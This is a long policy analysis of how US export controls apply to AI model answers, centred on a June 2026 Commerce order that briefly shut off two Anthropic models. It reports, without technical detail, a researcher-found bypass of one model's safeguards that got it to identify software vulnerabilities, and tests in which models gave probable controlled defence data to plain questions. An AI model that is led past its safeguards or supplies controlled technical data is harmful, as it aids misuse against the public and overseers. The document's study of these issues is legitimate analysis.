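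The question is simplest inside an AI company, where the employer has already seen its foreign employees' identity papers. These employees may use unreleased models that are more capable and have fewer safeguards, so an answer containing controlled information could be a deemed export to the employee's country. The Institute recommends the same technology control plans that universities and defence firms use, with logs of what staff ask the models.

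When anyone can download a model's weights, its answer may have no exporter. A person in Tehran who runs such a model on a home computer receives nothing from an American server when the model answers.

### Whether an answer is already public

Much of the information in models' answers comes from the open internet, and published information is outside export control, so the great majority of technical answers are probably excluded. The Institute gives three reasons why some are not: a model can combine public facts into something new, some of its sources may not qualify as public, and a reply to one person is not itself a publication.

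The table applies these points to different answers about blade cooling. It assumes that any unpublished detail would be on a control list.

| What the answer contains | Under the EAR | Under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| A textbook explanation in new words | Published | Public domain |
| Figures from an obscure but open website | Published | Depends on how they became public |
| Facts from ten papers, arranged as a design procedure | Disputed | Disputed |
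| A hole shape that the model calculated and no source contains | Not published | Not public domain |
| A drawing that someone leaked online | Unclear | Not safely public |

The textbook row is easy because the exclusion covers information however it is worded. A teacher who explains a published equation in her own words has not created new technology, and neither has a model that does the same. Copyright makes no difference, since BIS confirmed in 2016 that copyrighted information can still count as published.

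BIS was also generous about websites. One commenter on the 2016 rule complained that people could exploit a loophole by posting technology on an obscure site for an unspecified time, but the agency left the definition unchanged. Another pointed out that the definition does not address material posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and replied that other laws deal with such cases. A provider whose training data includes a leaked commercial drawing therefore cannot be sure of its position under the EAR.

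The design procedure is the hardest case. Each fact in it is public, but an engineer might have needed months to find the ten papers and see how they fit together. The Institute counts this kind of structured guidance as one way a model can create new controlled information. Executive Order 13526, which governs classified information, gives this argument some support because it lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that the separate facts do not.

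The EAR's definition of published information contains no equivalent provision, which is a good reason to resist the Institute's reading. If arranging public facts were enough to make them controlled, a human author could need a licence to send a foreign colleague an unpublished literature review. A more workable test would be whether the answer contains a technical result that a reader could not find in any public source. Under that test, the ordered list of published steps would count as published, but the newly calculated hole shape would not. Some answers would still be difficult to classify, such as one that uses a coating from one paper to solve a problem described in another. No public source contains that solution, but a competent engineer who read both papers might consider it obvious.

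The calculated hole shape might still be public because anyone could have asked for it. The service is open to the public, and the next person to ask the same question may get much the same answer. The EAR already treat information as published if it is available through a subscription that anyone can buy.

But the comparison with subscriptions is as weak here as it is in sanctions law, because only the user sees what a model writes for them. A consulting engineer who accepts any client does not publish the advice she gives each one privately. The Institute makes essentially this argument, and it is persuasive. Many providers also refuse customers in certain countries, which makes it harder for them to claim that their answers are available to the public without restriction.

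If the Canadian in Toronto posts the model's reply on an open website, the information becomes published under the EAR and later readers need no licence, but the reply was still private when the provider sent it. Under the ITAR, the user could not safely assume that posting the reply puts it in the public domain.

### The free-speech objection

If written answers require a licence, people must get the government's permission before communicating. The First Amendment to the US Constitution generally forbids this kind of prior restraint. Two cases from the 1990s, both about encryption software, tested how far that protection limits export controls.

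Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one that his source code was protected speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the encryption rules first. A judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003.

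Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed book chapter containing such code but needed a licence to put the programs online. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court left the rules in place and sent the case back to a lower court to consider in light of the relaxed regulations. The EAR still treats printed and electronic code differently, and BIS kept that distinction in its 2016 revision.

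If computer code counts as speech, a plain-English explanation of blade cooling should too. But both plaintiffs were people who wanted to publish their own work to the world. A model's reply is private and not written by a person, and courts have only begun to consider whose speech it is. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech.

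That right would help some of the four users more than others. The green-card holder lives in the United States and has First Amendment rights there. The Supreme Court has held that foreign citizens outside American territory do not have constitutional rights, so the student in Munich would depend on the provider to assert its own rights. The Berman Amendment would not replace that protection, because it limits only sanctions.

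The government can restrict even protected speech if its interest is strong enough. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the article's author said he had pieced it together from public sources. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material. The order rested on nuclear secrecy law and no higher court reviewed it, but it shows that a judge may block the publication of facts assembled from public sources when the danger seems great enough. Judges also tend to defer to the government on exports, and Cremean expects them to uphold the agencies' decisions.

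The First Amendment is therefore more likely to defeat a broad rule than a narrow one. A ban on explaining jet engines to foreigners would restrict much harmless speech. A licence requirement for unpublished details of a fighter engine would be much easier to defend, whether an engineer or a model supplied them.

### What the agencies have not said

As of December 2026, neither the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) nor the State Department appears to have published guidance on generated answers. At the end of May 2026, none of the opinions in BIS's *Advisory Opinions* dealt with the answers of AI models, and the newest, from September 2023, interpreted the word "gene". BIS publishes only selected opinions on how its rules apply, so it may have given other advice privately. The June 2026 order named two models but did not identify any controlled answers. The November 2026 rule concerns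 chips and computing power, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Some points are reasonably settled. The Commerce Control List no longer has a specific entry for the weights of advanced models. BIS does not treat merely using software on an American server as exporting it. Published information stays outside the EAR when a model repeats it.

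The disputes concern the small share of answers that contain unpublished, listed technology. Such an answer is probably an export, and the provider is probably the exporter, but no court has decided either question. It is even less certain how much a model must add to public facts before the result is new. BIS or the State Department could settle much of this by publishing an opinion with worked examples, as BIS did for cloud computing in 2009. The Institute also wants them to set stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies than for ordinary dual-use information, because no filter will catch every controlled answer.

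## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 assumed that using a model remotely counts as an export. For the next 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign person use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company switched both models off for everyone instead of separating foreign users from American ones.

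### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday, 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The company says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

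US officials had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to share advanced models with the government up to 30 days early. Participation was voluntary, and the order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

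Then Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify some software vulnerabilities. The two sides disagree about what followed. Rozenshtein reports that, according to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort when it refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. Anthropic did not mention an earlier request in its statement of 12 June. It wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, that the vulnerabilities involved were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

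Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday. Spencer Fane writes that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, but Fable 5 was still replying more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived. The programmer Simon Willison published on his blog the log of a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came at about 9:58 p.m., and the next attempt failed.

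### Who needed a licence

The letter required an individual licence before any export, reexport, transfer or deemed export of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic summarised this as a ban on access by "any foreign national". That summary is too broad because green-card holders are foreign nationals in ordinary speech but not foreign persons in export law. It is also too narrow because the letter also covered destinations and so could apply to Americans abroad.

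The table shows how the letter would apply to the four users and two other cases, if using a model counts as exporting it.

| Who asks | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The green-card holder, in the US | No | Not a foreign person |
| The Munich student | Yes | A foreign person, and outside the US |
| The Canadian in Toronto | Yes | A foreign person, and outside the US |
| The Tehran user | Yes | Outside the US, whatever their nationality |
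| A US citizen working in Toronto | Yes | Outside the US |
| A Chinese group's Delaware subsidiary, with American staff in Ohio | No | Incorporated in the US |

The letter treated every foreign country alike, so it made no difference whether the Canadian had once been an Iranian citizen.

Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's online portal, and the licence requirement was to last until BIS revised or withdrew it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). But under one of the regulations that Lutnick cited, BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, and the applicant must disclose everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user involved. Anthropic would have nothing to disclose when applying for an ordinary Canadian programmer, but the application would still face a presumption of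 denial.

### The exemption of 26 June and the withdrawal of 30 June

Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent another that let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, all US-based companies or federal agencies. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* reports that the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

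For the listed organisations, the government had stopped asking about nationality and was relying on the employer instead. This order therefore did not stop an Iranian engineer on a work visa at a listed company from using Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, while an American schoolteacher could not use Fable 5 because Anthropic still had it switched off for everyone.

OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners in the same period, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers", according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

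On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three commitments that Anthropic had made in return:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

BIS had also updated its evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, according to Cyber Security News (2026). None of the three commitments requires Anthropic to check anyone's nationality. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. The approved American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic wrote that it was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners, including those abroad.

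Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane objects that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm is not neutral, since it represented a company that sued over the order, but the lack of criteria and notice would also make it hard for a provider to plan.

### A regulation about military intelligence

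Lutnick cited two legal bases. One was section 744.22 of the EAR, set out in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. Its general rule stops exporters from knowingly supplying items for military-intelligence purposes in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few embargoed countries, or to those countries' military-intelligence organisations, such as Russia's GRU. Paragraph (b) lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that the item will be used for those purposes or by those organisations, or diverted to them.

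Harvard Law Review calls it odd that Commerce used a rule about a defined set of countries to restrict nationals of every foreign country, and notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has regularly sent is-informed letters about chip exports to China, but those concerned specific counterparties. The article calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

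A close reading of paragraph (b) narrows the mismatch, because the countries it names are those where an item might end up, wherever it is first shipped. BIS could require a licence for a shipment to Malaysia if it expected someone there to pass the goods to Chinese military intelligence. By the same reasoning, it could restrict access in Toronto if users there might pass the model's answers to the GRU. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis in the public record, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

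Even so, "specific exports" is a strange way to describe every export to every foreigner. Nationality is also a poor guide to diversion. A person in Ohio can forward an answer as easily as a person in Toronto, but the letter did not restrict Americans in the United States or the Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese group.

### The power over emerging technology

The other basis was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The Act requires the government to run an interagency process to identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security. As part of that process, the government must allow a period for public comment and consider how far other countries have developed the same technology. Commerce must then control the technologies identified, and may start with interim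 controls, such as informing a company that it needs a licence.

The provision does not forbid a worldwide requirement, but Congress evidently expected controls to vary by country. It told the Secretary to consider existing lists of restricted countries and the likely uses and users. It required controls only for countries under a US embargo, subject to exceptions.

The same provision makes the Berman Amendment, which normally limits only sanctions, relevant to the order. Congress barred Commerce from using this power on technology described in section 1702(b), which contains the amendment. No court has tested the argument that a model or its answers are informational materials. A ruling accepting it could have undermined this basis for the order, but not the one in section 744.22.

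Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security could instead publish a control in 0Y521, a temporary category on the Commerce Control List, once it has identified the technical features that concern it. This would be more transparent, because other developers could see whether the control covered their models.

### The government's defence of the order

According to Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter, Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler later defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about a *Wall Street Journal* story that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the story.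 He told her the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

When she pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), handles such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order. Their view could still be consistent with the order if officials believed that even a small gap was too dangerous in a model this capable.

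Kessler also testified that the order had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one, because the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to sign off on is-informed letters. This argument is good for section 744.22, which gives the power to BIS alone, but weaker for section 4817, where the interim controls apply to technology that the interagency process has identified. Commerce could respond that "interim" must mean it can act before the process is complete. The text leaves some room for that reading, and no judge has ruled on it.

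### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Representative Sam Liccardo's office. They asked whether Commerce had followed the process for identifying emerging technologies and what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had evaluated them by the same standard, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first. They asked for a reply by 26 June.

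At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies, without transparent rules that apply to all of them. Criticism also came from Keith Self, a Texas Republican, who asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement.

Ami Bera, a California Democrat, questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the path in the executive order. Developers are therefore likely to treat the voluntary scheme as nearly compulsory.

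### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to set the order aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the suit. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could not win back ground lost to competitors during a suspension.

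Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Its situation also shows how hard it would have been to apply the order customer by customer. A registration check would have cleared Legion as an American company, but the people who needed the model included foreign nationals, whom the order barred. To comply without a full shutdown, Anthropic would have needed to know who at Legion was using the model.

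Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court ruled on that question or on either of the order's legal bases.

### Why a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

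In its first statement, on 12 June, Anthropic wrote only that it had to disable the models for all customers "to ensure compliance". Commentators soon supplied what became the usual explanation. On 15 June, Rozenshtein wrote that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, and Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, gave the same reason. Anthropic confirmed this in its post of 30 June, writing that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

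That sentence is narrower than some accounts of it suggest. It concerns what Anthropic could do immediately, on a Friday evening, and does not address what a provider could build in six months. Anthropic also did not say which checks it had considered or why they would have failed.

The treatment of Mythos 5 suggests that the deadline mattered a great deal. Only a few partners had the model, and Anthropic could have asked each of them which employees were US persons. It could also have identified its own foreign staff from personnel records. Neither step would have required checking the public's nationality, but both would have taken time.

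The penalties also favoured a full shutdown. Suppose a million foreign persons were using Fable 5 and a quick check caught 99 percent of them. The other 10,000 would still have access, and at the maximum civil fine of about $370,000 for each violation:

10,000 × $370,000 = $3.7 billion

Regulators seldom seek the maximum penalty, but Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and export law imposes no fine for refusing to serve an American. Customers like Legion might have had contract claims against Anthropic, although Legion sued the government instead. A cautious lawyer would probably have recommended switching the models off even if Anthropic had a fairly good way to check nationality.

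There may also be a simpler reason why the ban reached everyone. If Sacks and the official quoted by Axios are right, the administration had first wanted the model withdrawn or paused for all users. Export law gives Commerce power over exports and foreign persons, but not the power to forbid Americans to use an American product at home. An order against all foreigners, effective at once, produced the withdrawal that officials had already requested. No published document shows that they intended this, and the letter refers to foreign military intelligence. Still, the sequence is a reason to doubt that the order reflected a considered judgement that foreigners were the danger.

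The shutdown also affected close allies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web. An order limited to the countries named in section 744.22 would not have covered the institute.

### A better safeguard for every user

Officials told Anthropic they feared that someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find flaws in software. A bypass works the same way regardless of the user's nationality, so a nationality rule could only have reduced the number of people who could try it.

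Anthropic responded by training an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. According to the company's figures, it stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It applies to every Fable 5 user, and blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, which affects American programmers along with everyone else.

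It isn't certain how much the classifier contributed to the government's change of mind. In his withdrawal letter, Lutnick relied on Anthropic's commitments and the updated risk evaluation, and the company was under commercial pressure to settle. But Commerce did accept the return of Fable 5 to users worldwide without any nationality check, less than three weeks after calling the risk of diversion unacceptable.

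Anthropic argued that there had been little to protect. It reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working demonstration of an exploit. Hoefer calls this an incremental-risk argument, meaning that a control achieves little if an adversary can get the same help elsewhere. He also describes the alternative of restricting any model with a sensitive capability, whatever else is available, because a government cannot take a capability back once it has spread. That is a serious argument for acting early, but it supports restricting the model and gives no particular reason to exempt US persons in the United States.

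Hoefer mentions a claim, from a single source, that officials also worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says the government never raised this with it. If the claim is true, the focus on foreigners is easier to understand, because the danger came from particular people and restricting who could use the model would have made some sense. That danger would have justified excluding the group and perhaps others like it, which is roughly what section 744.22 already allowed. It would not have required Legion's developers in Canada to stop work.

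## Whether a model can recognise controlled information

The June 2026 order restricted two whole models, so nobody had to decide which of their answers contained controlled information. A narrower rule that restricted only those answers would require that decision, which should depend only on an answer's content, not on who is asking.

### What a correct decision needs

An exporter can often begin by asking someone else. BIS's *What is an ECCN?* advises contacting the manufacturer, since a company that has exported an item before has probably classified it already. A model that has just composed a paragraph on blade cooling has nobody to ask. It has to settle four things from the text:

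1. which item the information is about, and whether that item is on the Munitions List, the Commerce list or neither;
2. which entry covers the item, and whether its figures pass the entry's thresholds;
3. whether the information is "required" to reach the controlled performance;
4. whether the same content was already public.

If a model gets each of these right 95 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four right in 0.95⁴ of cases, or about 81 percent. In practice some mistakes would not matter, because published information is free under the EAR whatever the other answers are. A model that finds the same content in an open journal therefore doesn't need the other answers. Failing to find it is much weaker evidence that it is unpublished, since it may be in a book that no search engine covers.

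The second step involves more than looking up a number. In the eCFR's text of the Commerce list, double quotation marks show that a term is defined elsewhere in the EAR, and single marks show that its definition applies only to a particular entry. An unmarked term may still have a special definition. The lists also change. In July, BIS (2026) issued a rule to cover certain firearm sound suppressors that were leaving the Munitions List. A model relying on older training data would apply the wrong set of rules to them unless it looked up the current text.

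### A worked example: film cooling

In film cooling, air flows out through small holes in a turbine blade and forms a thin layer that shields the metal from the hot gas. A student might make four increasingly specific requests about this technique.

| Request | What the classification depends on | Result under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how film cooling works | Textbooks already explain it | Not controlled |
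| Explain why engineers shape the holes | Open journals discuss it | Not controlled if the reply keeps to what they contain |
| Choose a hole layout for a blade in gas at 1,450 °C | The figure is above the 1,420 °C threshold in entry 9E003 | Could be controlled |
| Explain how a factory would make those holes | The size, shape and angle of the holes | Could be controlled under a separate paragraph |

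The classification could change at the third request, because the temperature seems to put the blade on the list, but it still depends on the reply. A summary of a published comparison of layouts remains public information, but if the model works out a new layout for this blade, it may be supplying technology required to develop a listed item.

The student may also be quoting the wrong temperature. The entry refers to the average gas temperature at the blade's leading edge while the engine runs steadily at its maximum continuous rating. If the student's figure is the temperature where the gas leaves the combustor, or a brief peak at take-off, the relevant temperature could be below 1,420 °C.

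A lower figure would not settle whether the technology is controlled either. 9E003 also covers technology for the hot-section parts of civil engines derived from military ones, and for parts made from certain ceramic composites, with no temperature threshold for either. Military funding could also bring the technology under the ITAR. A model can't tell any of this from a request for a hole layout, and the student may not know it.

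The fourth request shows that an exemption is easy to misapply. The paragraph on making cooling holes does not cover plain cylindrical holes that run straight through a part from one external surface to another. A model that shortened this to an exemption for "straight round holes" would probably clear many film-cooling holes by mistake, because those holes start at a channel inside the blade rather than at an external surface.

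The model could ask the student about the alloy or the engine. It could also avoid much of the problem by using only material it can trace to a public source. The student would get less help with a new design, but a reply that cites an open paper is far easier to clear than one the model worked out itself.

### The Law Reform Institute's tests

The only published tests of models against the Munitions List appear to be the Law Reform Institute's, described in Just Security. The Institute asked publicly available models from four leading US developers about several categories of defence articles. It used plain questions, without jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). An ITAR expert, who had previously analysed for the State Department whether items were covered by the regulations, judged the answers. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled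 technical data in at least one category.

This is good evidence that ordinary questions can draw out such information, but it doesn't show how often. The Institute calls the tests a proof of concept and doesn't report how many questions it asked or how often they succeeded. It also kept the categories secret to avoid providing a guide to getting round the rules, which is reasonable but prevents anyone else from repeating the tests. Nobody checked the answers' accuracy by building anything, and the article doesn't explain how the expert established that the content wasn't already public, which can be the hardest part of the decision.

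The tests measured what models produce, not whether they can recognise controlled information. Nobody reports asking the models to classify their own answers. A model might have identified an answer as technical data if asked, but still have given it because it had no instruction to withhold it. The results are therefore better evidence of missing safeguards than of limits in the models' ability.

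### Studies of automated classification

No published study appears to have tested language models on assigning ECCNs, the entry codes on the Commerce list. The closest, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening* by Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues, tested the simpler task of deciding whether export controls applied to British research projects. The team gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, two models from 2024, descriptions of 50 projects and compared the models' decisions with those of a compliance officer at the University of Liverpool.

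GPT-4o agreed with the officer 73.5 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 70.2 percent. The scores are consistent with a set of 43 projects, probably because the officer marked the other seven as ambiguous. Only about a third of the 43 were controlled, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 65 percent, which makes both models' scores modest.

Most of the errors were false alarms. When GPT-4o classified a project as controlled, it was wrong about 41 percent of the time, while it missed about 17 percent of the controlled projects. Giving the models the UK control list made almost no difference. A flowchart based on the university's procedure helped much more, raising the scores of GPT-4o to 86 percent and Llama 3.3 to 84 percent. However, the team seems to have refined its prompts using feedback on the same projects, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

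Two other results are more worrying. On the ambiguous projects, GPT-4o still reported average confidence between 82 and 92 percent. A well-calibrated model should be less sure when an expert cannot decide, but Alotaibi and colleagues take this stability as a sign of good calibration. The team also added a foreign partner to a project that both models had judged uncontrolled. Neither model changed its answer when the partner was the University of Amsterdam, but both switched to "controlled" when it was King Saud University in Saudi Arabia, and reclassified the technology as dual-use in their explanations.

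A partner's country can affect whether a project needs a licence, but not what the technology is. This one project does not show how common the error is, but it suggests that a classifier meant to judge content should not see any information about nationality.

In mid-2026, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, for *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*. They gave it some example questions and a tool for looking up federal regulations. The model combined the Commerce list with definitions from another part of the EAR and converted units correctly. It also identified a controlled Nvidia circuit board from a photograph. IAPS calls the results promising but gives no accuracy figure.

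The questions may have been too easy. According to one of the model's replies, the figures in the description matched the thresholds in a particular entry, and such a match amounts to a hint. Real documents contain many irrelevant figures and may omit the one that matters. Recognising a famous product is also easier than deciding whether a paragraph of advice is "required" for making one.

*ATLAS* (2025) is a harder test of a related task, assigning the ten-digit codes that importers use for US tariffs. The best model got 40 percent of the codes fully right, 15 percentage points more than GPT-5-Thinking. Tariff codes describe goods, so the task does not involve deciding whether information is "required" or "published". The models are also more than a year old.

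Existing tools leave the decision to a person. *Assisted Export Control Compliance*, a project page from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, describes a system that proposes possible ECCNs for a specialist to consider. It gives no accuracy figures. IAPS doubts that human review saves labour, because it believes that checking a classification takes as much work as making one. That seems too pessimistic if the system shows the entry and the figures it relied on. In a chat, though, nobody reviews the decision before the user sees the reply.

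### When harmless answers add up

The facts that decide a classification may be spread across a conversation. The student might mention the gas temperature in one message and ask about the holes forty messages later. A filter that checked only the latest reply would miss the temperature. Giving it the whole conversation would solve this, unless the student used several accounts or combined the answers on paper.

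A user might also start with a published blade design and ask for a series of small improvements. *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), reproduces a note from the EAR under which changing an existing design creates a new item, and information about the changed design is technology for that new item. After ten ordinary changes, the conversation might describe a blade that appears in no public source and operates above the threshold, though no single reply would contain the whole design.

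This is a stronger example of accumulation than a collection of published facts, whose legal status is disputed. Lavery's *Anatomy of AI projects from the vantage point of export controls* points to a related risk that a model trained on controlled information may repeat or combine it for users.

A system that flagged users as their related questions accumulated would mostly flag people who were studying. A student working through a textbook one chapter at a time asks dozens of questions, each building on the last, and someone designing a blade might cover the same subjects in the same order.

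### Why a safety filter is not an export classifier

Providers already test and filter their models for dangerous content, but the dangers they look for differ from those that export controls address. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8 (2026) describes tests covering chemical and biological weapons, hacking, automated AI research and serious misbehaviour by the model itself. An entry on an export control list may concern something much less alarming, such as a longer-lasting blade for an airliner's engine.

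A filter trained on dangerous topics would therefore miss some controlled information and block some that is not controlled. It could let through a harmless-sounding discussion of hole geometry that falls under 9E003, and block a question about published research on nerve agents that export law does not restrict. It would also treat the two cooling holes in the earlier example alike, although the list covers the technology for making only one of them.

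A provider could train a separate filter on export decisions, but it would need many examples with reliable labels. Alotaibi and colleagues name the lack of such data as one of the field's main limitations. Even a very good filter would also raise many false alarms, because controlled answers are probably rare. Suppose one technical answer in 10,000 contains controlled information. A filter catches 99 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. For every million answers, the result would be:

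- controlled answers caught: 99 of 100
- harmless answers flagged: 1 percent of 999,900, or about 10,000

Only about one in a hundred flagged answers would contain controlled information. If the filter blocked every answer it flagged, it would stop 99 controlled answers and about 10,000 harmless ones, and it would miss one controlled answer.

### How quickly classification could improve

There are good reasons to expect models to become much better at this soon. The weak scores come from old models, and Opus 4.8 was not Anthropic's most capable model even when IAPS tried it. Classification mostly involves following cross-references through a long regulation, comparing figures and searching for earlier publications, and models with search tools now carry out long pieces of expert work like this. Just Security's objection that classification takes an expert hours is weaker if a model can do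 the same work in minutes. A provider could also run a quick check on every reply and send only the few doubtful ones for slower analysis.

The government could speed this up. IAPS recommends that BIS run a pilot programme on realistic cases. BIS's past decisions could supply the reliable labels that researchers lack. If BIS published the scores, providers would learn how far to trust their own classifiers.

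Better reasoning would not tell a model who paid for an engine's development, or settle how much the model must add to public facts before the result counts as new. A capable model could at least recognise that a fact is missing and ask for it, as a human specialist would. Models will probably improve more slowly at identifying users, because a question about turbine blades does not reveal the user's citizenship, however well the model understands the regulations.

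## Whether a provider can establish who is asking

A provider can usually estimate where a user is, and it can ask to see a passport. But export law often requires a more specific fact, such as whether an Iranian citizen holds a green card or whether a Canadian once held another citizenship. Most signals an online service can collect don't show either of these.

### What users say and how they write

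A provider can ask users their nationality, but users can easily lie. Most people have no reason to lie, so their answers are fairly reliable. Someone collecting fighter-engine data for a foreign military will give whichever answer gets them the data. Honest answers can also be incomplete. For example, a green-card holder might mention only being Iranian.

A provider could use a form to ask users for every citizenship and permanent residency they hold or have held. Honest users would supply most of the information the law requires, though few people expect such questions from a chat service. The provider would also have to compare the answers with its other records, because BitGo's settlement showed the risk of ignoring logs that conflict with what users say.

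Language is weaker evidence than a direct answer. A message in Persian may come from Iran, Afghanistan or Tajikistan, or from someone whose family left decades ago. The Munich student may write in German and look like any other German user. Small errors in English can hint at a person's first language, but millions of naturalised citizens make the same errors, and export law treats them like any other citizens. A user who wants to hide these clues can have another model rewrite the message.

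### IP addresses, phone numbers and payment cards

An IP address can indicate where a device is, but it does not show the user's citizenship. It is better evidence of location when it points to a restricted place than when it points elsewhere. Few people would use a VPN to appear to be in Tehran, so an address there probably means the device is there, whereas an address in Frankfurt may belong to a VPN.

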